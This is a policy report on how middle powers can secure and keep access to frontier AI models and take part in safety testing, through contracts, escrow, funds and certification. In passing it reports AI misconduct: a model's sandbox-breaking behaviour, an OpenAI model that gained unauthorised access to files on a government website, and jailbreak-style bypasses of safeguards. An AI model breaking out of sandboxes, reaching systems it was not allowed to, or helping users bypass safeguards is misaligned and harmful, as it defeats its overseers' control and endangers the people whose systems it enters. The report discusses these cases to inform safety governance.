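Testing did resume. UK AISI examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In December it published results on two of OpenAI's models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute had spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and that GPT-6.2 Astra cracked it in just over five hours. When models can beat new tests this quickly, an institute that loses access for a few months may not know which of its tests are still hard enough to be useful.

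A company's promise doesn't bind its government. The government needed a legal order to stop access in June, but may have needed only a request in September. Britain's access was interrupted even though it was about as well placed as a middle power can be, with an institute that Bloomberg calls the best-funded government body of its kind. Its position probably helped to shorten the interruption. Kenya's institute couldn't count on similar help, such as a royal summit.

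Both interruptions were also fairly short, so a government should lower p, its estimate of the chance that access will last, without treating every promise as worthless. A ministry has to consider how likely it is to lose the model and how long it could manage without it.

### Notice periods and continuity clauses

The easiest protection to obtain is a contract in which the company promises, say, 90 days' notice before it changes or ends a service, because only the company and the customer have to agree. This protects a hospital against a price rise or the retirement of an old model. It wouldn't have helped in June, because the order took effect immediately and a company will normally obey its government rather than honour a notice period.

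A company can promise to resist such orders. RUSI cites Microsoft's pledge to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. An AI developer might have a case, because American law on the matter is unsettled. Export controls traditionally cover things that cross a border, whereas a foreign customer usually sends queries to a model that stays in the United States (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). But a lawsuit can take longer than the 18 days the June controls lasted, and a developer that wants government contracts may prefer to negotiate.

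A more modest clause could guarantee access to the previous model whenever the newest one becomes unavailable. That would have worked in June, when Anthropic's older models kept running. The customer would have to test the switch regularly, since software built around one model may fail with another.

### Agreements between governments

An agreement with the provider's government would commit the party that caused both interruptions. Each government would have to sign it, and the developers would still have to cooperate.

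The record so far isn't encouraging. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement that included sharing access to models (AI Security Institute, 2024), but it didn't prevent the September request. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute later that year weren't legally binding either (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A treaty would be a stronger commitment, but it would take longer to negotiate and would almost certainly contain an exception for national security.

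Lutnick's letter of 26 June suggests a more practical arrangement. Before a crisis, Washington could put an ally's testing institute, hospitals and power companies on a standing list of organisations exempt from any new control on a model. The Commerce Department could remove a name as quickly as it added one, so the agreement should require it to consult the ally first. No court would enforce that promise, but a government that broke it would have to explain itself to an ally whose help it may soon want.

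### Running the model abroad

A recipient could ask the company to run the model in a data centre within the recipient's borders. The company, its government and the data centre's operator would all have to agree. The arrangement would protect the recipient in a shortage of computing power, because the company couldn't easily divert the data centre's chips to customers at home.

Moving the weights abroad offers much less protection against a political decision. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, and a company that controls the software can switch off a model in Seoul from San Francisco. The move may even strengthen Washington's legal position, because the weights have clearly crossed a border. The company would probably refuse to let the recipient keep the model running against its wishes, since that would mean handing over its most valuable asset.

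Escrow is meant to make promised access harder to withdraw. The provider gives the model's weights to a neutral party, which releases them to the recipient, or runs the model for the recipient, if the provider withdraws access without a permitted reason. Businesses already use escrow for ordinary software in case the supplier goes bankrupt. With a frontier model, the provider is most likely to withdraw access because its government objects. If the US government ordered an American company to cut off access, an escrow agent in California would have to obey too. An agent in Switzerland might not, but the US government would first have to approve an arrangement designed to preserve access even if the government later objected.

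The neutral party would also need the software that runs the model, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, engineers and enough chips. A stored model also soon becomes outdated. Escrow looks more feasible for an older model that an institute wants to keep for repeat tests, because a leak would harm the provider less.

### Other suppliers and open-weight models

A country can contract with two developers, and only the developers need to agree. This worked briefly for Britain. UK AISI didn't receive Mythos 5.1, but it did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A few weeks later, news broke that the White House had made its request to both companies. According to DW, OpenAI had also received a request to limit an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Having two American suppliers protects a country if one goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but not if the US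 government restricts access to both. Adding a Chinese supplier would spread the political risk, but it would also expose the country to a second government's decisions.

Using an open-weight model requires no continuing consent. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The remaining lag would matter most to cyber defenders, such as a team protecting a power grid. They would also need their own chips and engineers in place before an emergency began.

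Both of those models come from Chinese companies. A member of the House of Lords who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said that Britain shouldn't rely on such models and should train its own. A jointly built model might also let countries avoid dependence. Developers may also stop releasing the weights of their best models, so a country should download and test its chosen fallback now. A downloaded model can't replace research access, because an institute can't find the flaws in Mythos by studying DeepSeek.

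### Counter-leverage

A recipient can try to ensure that withdrawing access would hurt the provider's country. British ministers have a similar idea. The minister in the Lords described sovereignty as leverage over parts of the AI supply chain, through "technologies that no one else can live without", and cited a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. Countries that already supply essential equipment have such leverage without needing the provider to agree to anything, but their own companies would lose sales if they used it.

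This kind of leverage is better at deterring a long cut-off than a short one. The Netherlands wouldn't stop selling chip-making machines over an 18-day suspension, and Washington knows this. If the Dutch did stop, the US could retaliate in trade or defence. Britain's hardware plan will take years to create a comparable product.

Governments could also use legal power over developers to secure access. The EU can already require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a UK regulator with similar powers. Parliament could create one without American consent. Such powers would help if a company were unwilling to share. But if Washington forbade sharing, the company would have to break one country's law or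 leave the smaller market.

Customers may have more influence than regulators, because providers lose business when access looks unreliable. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the software security firm Black Duck said that security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on such services. RUSI warns that further restrictions could push countries towards Chinese open models, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Washington therefore has a self-interested reason to make its promises believable. That reason is weaker for the most dangerous models, where officials may accept lost sales to keep control.

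### The uranium fuel bank

Nuclear power offers a precedent for assured supply. Most countries with reactors buy enriched uranium from abroad and could lose that supply in a political dispute. They could build their own enrichment plants, but the same technology can produce material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, therefore set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power stations but not for weapons.

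The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and the first uranium arrived at its site in Kazakhstan in 2019. It can hold up to 90 tonnes, enough to run a typical large reactor for about three years. Donors provided $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity. The US, the EU, Norway, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates also contributed. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China so that fuel could leave the country.

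A country can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't obtain fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have accepted IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material, with no unresolved finding that it has diverted any. It pays the market price. It doesn't have to give up its right to enrich uranium, which mattered to developing countries that suspected the scheme was meant to keep the technology from them.

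The IAEA's uranium bank works as a promise because the original supplier has already handed over the uranium and can't withhold it if it later falls out with a customer. The IAEA agreed the conditions for access before any crisis, so a country in trouble doesn't have to win a political argument about whether it deserves help. The bank is meant as a last resort and countries have continued to buy their fuel commercially, so it is hard to measure how much reassurance it has provided.

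An AI equivalent of the nuclear fuel bank might keep a recent frontier model in a guarded data centre in a neutral country and let members query it if they lost access elsewhere. Members would have to meet safety conditions, as the fuel bank's customers do. But unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a model is out of date within a year, so providers would have to restock the reserve with every generation and could refuse each time. A thief who copied the weights could also use them indefinitely, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel. A model bank would therefore probably hold last year's models. These could keep routine services such as a tax office running, but they wouldn't replace early access to the newest systems for testers or cyber defenders.

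### Why providers want a right to suspend

A provider has good reasons to refuse an unconditional promise. Anthropic thinks no company can currently make a model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and that someone will probably find a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A provider would need to suspend access within hours if that happened, if thieves obtained a customer's login, or if the model itself started to misbehave. Recipients would often want the suspension too. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

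The right to suspend access also makes providers more willing to offer it. In the earlier illustration, a moderate rise in the expected loss from misuse was enough to make a provider decline. Being unable to stop misuse once it had begun could easily raise the expected loss by that much. A recipient that insists on irrevocable access may therefore get only an older model or no access at all.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". It has proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. A high score could be grounds for suspension. If Anthropic's tests were right, the flaw reported in June would have scored low on the first measure, so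 officials would have had to show why the tests were wrong or name another danger.

A clause that the company, its government and the recipient could all sign might contain these terms:

- **Grounds.** The provider or its government may suspend access immediately for a serious bypass, theft, dangerous behaviour by the model or misuse by the recipient.
- **Reasons.** Within three days it explains the danger in writing to security-cleared staff at the recipient's institute.
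- **Time limit.** The suspension ends after 14 days unless the government renews it, after hearing from a technical panel that the parties chose in advance.
- **Continuity.** The previous model keeps running, and the institute keeps its research access unless the danger comes from the institute itself.
- **Matching duties.** While access is suspended, the recipient may stop lending staff and delay its payments, but it must still report serious dangers.

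The panel should advise rather than decide, because Washington is unlikely to let outsiders overrule it on national security. Even with an advisory panel, the June suspension would have needed renewal on 26 June, with reasons that allied experts could examine. Keeping the institute's research access would also benefit the provider, since UK AISI had already helped to test Fable's safeguards and could have checked the repair.

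The September dispute needs a different provision, because American officials wanted to go first and didn't claim that UK AISI was dangerous. RUSI asks whether the executive order's 30 days are the minimum a security review requires or only the period that proved negotiable. An agreement could give US agencies the first ten days alone. The partner's institute would then begin automatically unless Washington gave a specific reason for delay, which would leave British testers almost three weeks before the launch.

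Washington could break all of these terms, but it couldn't take away the recipient's right to stop lending staff and delay payments, because the recipient can do both by itself. How much this deters the withdrawal of access depends on what the country contributes. A provider would notice losing a team that regularly finds serious flaws, but might not notice losing one that translates test questions.

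## Offering computing power, money and training

Some benefits, such as training for evaluators, are much harder to take back than model access. Computing power, money and training can also appeal to countries that have little immediate use for the newest model.

The benefits a country wants will depend on what it lacks. A Ghanaian university with good researchers and no advanced chips would gain most from computing time. Canada can pay its own researchers, so it might prefer posts for them inside a frontier developer, where they could learn methods that no university teaches. Saudi Arabia and the UAE want chips and data centres. Ethiopia might choose cash or better internet connections, and Dennis and colleagues list basic digital infrastructure among the low-risk benefits that donors could fund immediately. Shares in AI companies would suit a government that expects its workers to lose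 income to foreign developers it can't easily tax. Kenya could contribute data as well as ask for it, because it may have better Kiswahili recordings than an American developer whose data includes plenty of English text.

### Benefits as payment for safety commitments

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of states with three commitments. Members would hold frontier AI on their territory to common safety standards. Those that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would also try to prevent non-members from acquiring dangerous systems, by protecting model weights from theft and controlling exports of chips and large-scale cloud computing. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on the risks and civilian uses of nuclear technology.

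The benefits compensate members for following the rules, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them. O'Keefe writes that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, so together they could refuse supplies to almost anyone. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help draft the offer from the start, partly because some developing countries feel the International Atomic Energy Agency's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short.

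The plan is most vulnerable to a member that collects its benefits and then leaves. Expulsion would stop future deliveries, but the country would still have its chips and any weights stored on them. O'Keefe says that benefits must be useful to recipients without leaving them dangerous assets if they defect. He also warns that arms-control bodies have persistently been short of money. His plan also depends heavily on American restraint, and he suggests that allies might eventually want formal procedures to check the more powerful members. After the suspension of June 2026, allies have good reason to ask for those procedures before they restrict more of their own exports.

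*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay written from the American government's point of view, builds on O'Keefe's plan. In one example, allies receive monitored access to private frontier models and in exchange work at home to prevent the spread of weaponised AI. The essay also suggests using benefits to protect the American lead. If other countries had less reason to race, a US-led project could slow down for safety work with less risk of losing that lead.

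The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient. Examples of power-sharing include unmonitored use of the best models or a real say in how they are deployed. The essay suggests that ordinary benefits might not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. Most middle powers would give up much less than China, but France or Canada could reasonably ask for more than a research grant if joining meant restraining Mistral or Cohere.

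Some of the cheapest incentives on the essay's long list involve other countries in the safety work. The United States could let them add their own tests to the set it uses on American models, or invite their scientists to join alignment projects. Either would reward a country for joining while getting some of the programme's work done.

The essay warns that promises may become less believable as AI advances, because a state with a decisive technological lead could break them with few consequences. This is a good reason to deliver benefits early. The essay recommends small, reversible steps and suggests that parties put valuable resources into escrow, which they would forfeit if they broke the agreement. Escrow suits money better than models, because models become obsolete when companies release newer ones. A donor could deposit three years of evaluators' salaries with a neutral bank before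 the recipient passes the laws it has promised.

### Why reserved computing time is safer than chips

Suppose an American company offers a Ghanaian institute the use of 100 advanced chips. The company can ship them to Accra, or keep them in its own data centre and reserve time on them for approved safety projects.

With reserved time, the company knows who is using the chips and how much computing each job takes. It can let the institute run existing models but not train new ones, or cap the size of a training run. If someone steals a password, it can close the account. Once the chips are in Accra, however, the institute can use them for anything or sell time on them to others. The company can refuse to send replacements, but the chips will keep working for years.

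The danger from exported chips depends on their number. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for a modern AI chip, 100 chips would take about 80 years to reach California's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take about a month. A small shipment therefore won't be enough to train a new frontier model, but it could be enough to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, since fine-tuning takes far less computing than training from scratch.

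Safety research often needs very little computing power. A hundred chips provide 2,400 chip-hours a day, enough for 120 studies like one by Uganda's Sunbird AI, which used 20. An offer of computing time can therefore be generous for safety researchers but much too small to train a frontier model.

Reserved computing time makes the recipient less independent, since the provider may see unpublished work and can end the arrangement. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7, calls access to AI infrastructure "fragile and reversible" and recommends joint governance, binding access rights and continuity clauses. It also favours small, efficient models, which reduce how much computing a country needs. Duke Deep Tech's account of a university event on the subject likewise concludes that shared computing widens participation only under transparent and legitimate rules. One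 compromise would be to put the chips in a regional data centre whose operator answers to several governments. The operator would check projects, and no single company or ministry could cut off a user.

American chip policy has mostly had aims other than drawing middle powers into safety research. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. It also covered the storage of advanced model weights. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect and prepare a simpler one, and Carnegie noted that chips are valuable as leverage in deals with individual countries. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended continuing to work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking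 the US in AI computing. It also recommended that Washington offer useful AI applications abroad so that fewer countries would want their own frontier-scale computing.

These conditions protect American security and market share, and they don't require the recipient to do any safety research. If a Gulf state can get chips by buying American technology and guarding it well, it won't lend evaluators to get them. A safety programme would have to persuade Washington to add a research commitment to such deals, or offer something the deals don't include.

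### A share of future profits

Money avoids most of these security problems. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed tying the amount an AI company pledges to its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

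In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The first $268 billion is exempt. The company owes $24 billion on its profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of about $488 billion.

O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that the promise would be cheap to make in advance. For a company with a 1 percent chance of such profits, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Their assumptions seem to imply a figure nearer $1 billion, but a company that hopes to earn trillions could afford either. They think American company law would allow the pledge, as it allows share options for executives, because courts look at the expected cost when the company makes the commitment, not at what it eventually pays.

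The clause might make AI development safer even before anyone pays. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which every competitor has signed. Part of the prize goes to good causes whichever company wins, so the companies compete only for the rest and have less to gain from racing. A serious competitor that refused to sign would still be racing for the whole prize.

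The clause has two weaknesses as a way to recruit countries. The money arrives after the breakthrough, when much of the safety work should already be finished, and it is supposed to benefit humanity broadly, so a country could expect a share without joining anything. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would find loopholes. They accept that taxes might be better overall, but point out that a pledge needs the consent of individual companies instead of a political majority and can send money across borders more easily than most taxes. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* criticises both the clause and universal basic income for relying entirely on redistribution.

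Shares in AI companies could pay out sooner. A programme could hold them in a fund and distribute dividends or sale proceeds to member governments. But a government that profits when a developer's share price rises has a reason to be lenient with that developer's models. If its institute also tests those models, someone else should manage the shares and the institute should have no say in when to sell.

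Governments could instead pay into a common fund. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests setting up AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks to support research, infrastructure and public data in developing countries. It bases this proposal on the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that rivalry between the US and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. With a common fund, no single donor would decide which country gets money, although a large donor could still cripple the fund by leaving.

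### Training and technology transfer

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer with training, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Like O'Keefe, Adan and colleagues want benefits and security controls in the same bargain, but they focus more on poorer countries, including what those countries need before they can use the benefits.

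A companion article, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), turned the ideas into proposals for India's AI summit in February 2026. India could use its national supercomputers to provide computing credits, host multilingual models and train officials and developers from partner countries. Owners of important AI techniques could pool their patents, as some drug makers have done for medicines. Developing countries would lead a review of AI's effects after release, including harms that international discussions rarely prioritise, such as biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work.

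That review would be safety work that a country could do without advanced chips. It would also give a reporting scheme evidence from places where developers have few staff. The datasets and models would be poor incentives because the initiative wants them to be public goods that anyone can use. Computing credits and training places are limited, so a programme could reserve some for members without keeping useful safety knowledge from everyone else.

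### Comparing the offers

The main offers differ on four tests. The entries are judgements about a typical version of each.

| Offer | Can members keep it from outsiders? | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it add to danger? | Does it build lasting capacity for safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time reserved for safety research | Yes | Yes, within minutes | A little, if the provider checks projects and use | Yes, if the country's own staff run the experiments |
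| Exported chips | Yes, through export licences | Only future deliveries and support | A lot in large numbers | Builds general AI capacity, which may never serve safety |
| Data | Only until someone leaks it | No, once the recipient has a copy | Little for most language data, a lot for weapons data | Yes, if it supports tests the country can repeat |
| Funded research posts | Yes | At the end of a contract | A little, because some skills also help build stronger models | Yes, while the posts last |
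| Training for evaluators | Yes | No | A little, for the same reason | Yes, unless the trainees leave |
| Cash | Yes | Only future payments | Little directly, though it frees money for other uses | Only if the country spends it on safety |
| Shares in AI companies | Yes | Depends on who holds them | Little, but they create a conflict of interest | No |
| Common fund | Yes, if its rules favour members | Not by one donor alone | Depends on what it pays for | Yes, if it pays running costs for years |

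The provider and the recipient country will disagree about the second test, because the provider wants to be able to withdraw a benefit and the country wants to know that it can't. They can settle part of this disagreement by considering how much harm each benefit could do if misused. Training is hard to misuse on a large scale, so the provider loses little by giving up the right to withdraw it. A large cluster of chips could be used to do serious harm, so the provider has good reason to keep control of it. A package could therefore give a country training and several years of salaries outright, along with computing time that the provider can suspend.

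Trained evaluators may still move to California for higher pay. A programme could reduce that loss by funding posts for them to return to at home and asking them to work there for a year or two in exchange for the training. If they then leave for another member's institute, the programme at least keeps their skills.

### What programmes have awarded

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers the best evidence that promised funding has actually been awarded. In February 2026 the UK government said it had awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101 proposals. Most of the countries with applicants therefore received no grants. An open competition will tend to favour countries that already have strong universities, which may be right for the research but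 won't build many new institutes.

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment project offers grants starting at £50,000, but only for research on alignment or on keeping AI under control. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, subject to due diligence. The institute can also provide computing credits and help from its own researchers. Australia's AI Safety Institute is among the project's other backers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and said the money would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

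The amount of computing power is harder to count. When the project launched in July 2025, the UK government announced "up to £5 million" in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, but researchers may use much less.

Several newer offers were still only announcements or open calls in the autumn of 2026:

- Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), published in August, offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's service for training models. The research must concern the safety of open-weight models.
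- Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, with applications due by 31 October. It gives priority to people who will work there in person, so a researcher in Nairobi would probably have to move.
- Astralis Foundation expects most of its grants for work on middle powers to be between $100,000 and $2 million. It closed applications on 23 October and promised final decisions within eight weeks, which means mid-December.

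An Indian researcher can apply for an Alignment Project grant whether or not India's government joins a safety programme. This openness is good for science, but it gives the government no incentive to join. A joint programme could keep the open competition unchanged and create a separate budget for member countries, to pay for posts at national institutes that the competition doesn't cover.

### What £1 million would buy

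Suppose the hypothetical institute described earlier received the Alignment Project's maximum grant of £1 million, and its six core staff tested four models a year for unsafe answers in the two national languages and for the ability to break into a hospital network.

The computing estimate uses the price that Dennis and colleagues gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, about $18 for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens. Each language test produces 15,000 answers. At 500 input and 500 output tokens per answer, a test costs $135, or at most twice that if a second model judges the answers.

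For each hacking test, the agent attempts each of 20 tasks 50 times. If every attempt uses 5 million tokens, half input and half output, each attempt costs $45, so the whole test costs $45,000. The exchange rate is the one implied by OpenAI's pledge, about $1.34 to the pound. The staff, equipment and travel costs are assumptions, and pay would vary greatly between Nairobi and Zurich.

| Item | Cost in the first year |
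|---|---|
| Six core staff at £80,000 each, including overheads | £480,000 |
| Part-time language markers, 600 hours at £25 | £15,000 |
| Computing for four language tests | £1,000 |
| Computing for four hacking tests | £134,000 |
| Secure room, practice network and logging equipment | £150,000 |
| Two three-month placements at a more experienced institute | £40,000 |
| Reserve for repairs, repeat tests and price rises | £180,000 |
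| **Total** | **£1,000,000** |

Almost half the money goes on core staff, and the language tests need hardly any computing. Cloud credits worth £500,000 would be of little use to this institute if it couldn't pay anyone to design the tests. A £50,000 grant wouldn't cover one member of staff for a year, but it could pay an existing team to write and check tests in several more languages.

The hacking estimate is much less certain. If a newer model cost five times as much to run, each test would cost about £168,000. The institute could then afford only two tests a year, even after cancelling the placements and spending almost all of its reserve. It would do better to ask the developer for free queries, which cost the developer less than the list price, and keep the cash for salaries.

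A one-year grant is also a poor basis for hiring. The equipment is a one-off purchase, so each later year would cost about £850,000, and three years would cost £2.7 million in total. The whole £27 million Alignment Project fund would therefore support ten such institutes for three years.

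## Getting safe models adopted, or building one together

Even a well-funded institute's test results change little unless buyers act on them. If a health ministry buys the same model whether it passes or fails, the developer has no commercial reason to fix it. A joint safety programme could therefore ask its members to adopt only models that meet an agreed standard. "Safe model" here means a model that has met such a standard, not necessarily one that is harmless.

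Adoption gives both member countries and developers a reason to take part. Ghana's hospitals would benefit from a model that other countries had already tested in the languages Ghanaian nurses speak. The developer would have a reason to meet the standard, because it would lose customers if it failed. But each member also gives up the right to buy uncertified models, so the certified ones have to be nearly as good.

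### From a standard to a purchase

Governments first have to agree on what the standard requires. It could cap the rate of dangerous answers in each national language, require a hacking test with the safeguards relaxed, and make the developer report serious incidents. The testing network's guidance and the framework promised in the Paris Declaration are a start, but governments still have to negotiate a pass mark. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo has urged smaller states to cooperate on interoperable safety standards, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Under such standards, a developer could use the same evidence in several countries.

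Some requirements will last longer than others. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, recommend emphasising rules about how a developer is run, such as staff ethics training, and adjusting the technical criteria as AI changes. A model passed Britain's hardest hacking test in hours, so a standard that named a particular test would soon be useless.

The programme then accredits testers after checking their skills, security and independence. The testers could be national institutes or private laboratories. A panel described in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* proposed a government-authorised market of private verifiers, whose certificates would work like the UL safety mark on electrical goods and make insurance easier to get. In a market, however, a developer can shop for the most lenient tester. To prevent this, the programme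 could assign the testers itself and have a second institute repeat some of the tests.

Next, members agree to recognise one another's results. Suppose ten countries each want 30 days with a new model. If they take turns, the last will finish after 300 days, when the model is probably out of date. With mutual recognition, South Korea's institute could run the hacking test while Kenya's tests the safeguards in Kiswahili, and the other eight members could accept both results. The institutes would have to use the same methods, because the network's early exercises showed how much small differences in method can matter.

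Governments can then write the standard into their own purchasing rules, which affect only what ministries buy. Making it a condition of market access is a much larger step, because that would forbid anyone to sell an uncertified model to a bank or a start-up. It also needs an enforcement agency, and Malaysia's minister Gobind Singh Deo warned at the session where Teo spoke that rules exist only on paper without one. Starting with procurement would let governments find out whether the tests work before imposing them on everyone else.

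Finally, someone has to test each update. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so each certificate would have covered the newest version for less than three months. New weights should probably require the full test, while a changed filter should require only a short one.

A commitment to use only certified models would probably exempt the armed forces. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their survey of middle-power rules partly because AI laws often exclude them. The EU's AI Act is the clearest case. Developers would still have to satisfy civilian buyers, but the commitment would not cover some of the most dangerous uses.

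### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. A country would pass if its laws met an international minimum and its regulator could enforce them. In one version, the country would have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, companies that use large amounts of computing for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The plan borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

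Certified countries would refuse imports of AI products from uncertified ones, including goods made with such AI anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips and models to those countries. In the plan's stronger form, a country must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. This addresses the enforcement problem in Barrett's work on climate treaties, where no government wants to bear the cost of punishing another. The law would make punishment the default, and a government would have to change the law to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger form is harder to launch and could unravel if one or two large markets left.

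Small countries could join cheaply because the organisation would monitor companies for them. An outside inspector can also be more credible. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix's remark, as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that nobody would much trust a sign saying a building's owner had inspected the lift. They also note that countries that fall short in aviation have received help. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train people there.

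Help in meeting oversight standards could itself be an incentive to join. Ho and colleagues note that future rules may limit powerful AI in countries with inadequate oversight, so a country that gets this help may also get better models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a single agency responsible for standards, inspections, and the sharing of access and benefits.

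Frontier states might like the plan because their own regulators would inspect their companies, which would keep technical secrets at home. But a serious drawback for middle powers is that the US would probably fail certification today, because American testing before release is voluntary. Members would then have to shut out every American model, including those whose developers had fully met the standard.

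Certifying individual models avoids this. Canada could buy a certified Anthropic model even if Washington had signed nothing. But the testers need deep access to the model, and Washington can interrupt that access, as it did to Britain in September. Model certification still seems the better place to start, since it can work with one willing developer and a few willing buyers.

### Making market access conditional

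In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers use the size of their markets to obtain safety commitments, in an article summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Under their proposal, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. They would also share testing facilities and bring a common agenda to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

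Developers need foreign customers. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that they recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, and that plans for new American data centres assume a more or less global market. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the participating countries provided a fifth of that, which is only an assumption, losing them would cost the company about $2.2 billion a quarter, far more than any test costs.

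Ball's point also shows why developers would resist slow testing. If a model earns most of its money in four months, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of that time. The countries should therefore test models before launch where they can, and promise a decision by a fixed date.

It is less clear that the countries would act together. In February 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations wrote that most middle powers were uninterested in joint AI regulation and cared more about innovation, citing Japan and India, which are both on LaForge and Orr's list. More than 30 political leaders have since called for more coordination, but turning away a popular product would be much harder than supporting that call.

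Washington would also object. Leicht concedes that a market-entry rule doesn't legally govern how an American company develops its models, but he argues that it affects development anyway because companies can't feasibly build a separate product for each large market. LaForge and Orr want the rule to have this effect, which is also why the US government might retaliate.

A narrower version would provoke less opposition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* recommends binding, reciprocal procurement focused on physical and industrial AI in regulated sectors such as transport, healthcare and telecommunications, where security and control matter more than price. Members could start by requiring certification for AI in hospitals and power grids, since people already expect strict rules for equipment in an operating theatre, though this would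 give members less leverage over developers.

### What a pass can show

Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 attempts. If the test resembles real use, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A government that sends the model 100,000 similar requests a day could still get up to 100 dangerous answers daily. Fewer failures are acceptable when the answers are instructions for making a pathogen than when they are bad tax advice, so the standard needs different limits for different harms.

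Cihon and colleagues describe two common ways certification can fail. In one, the developer gets the certificate without really changing its practices. For example, it might write a good incident plan but never train anyone to use it. In the other, the developer meets every requirement, but the requirements don't achieve their purpose. For example, a model might refuse every harmful request on the official list but answer the same requests when someone rewords them. Unannounced checks help with the first problem, and new, secret test questions help with the second.

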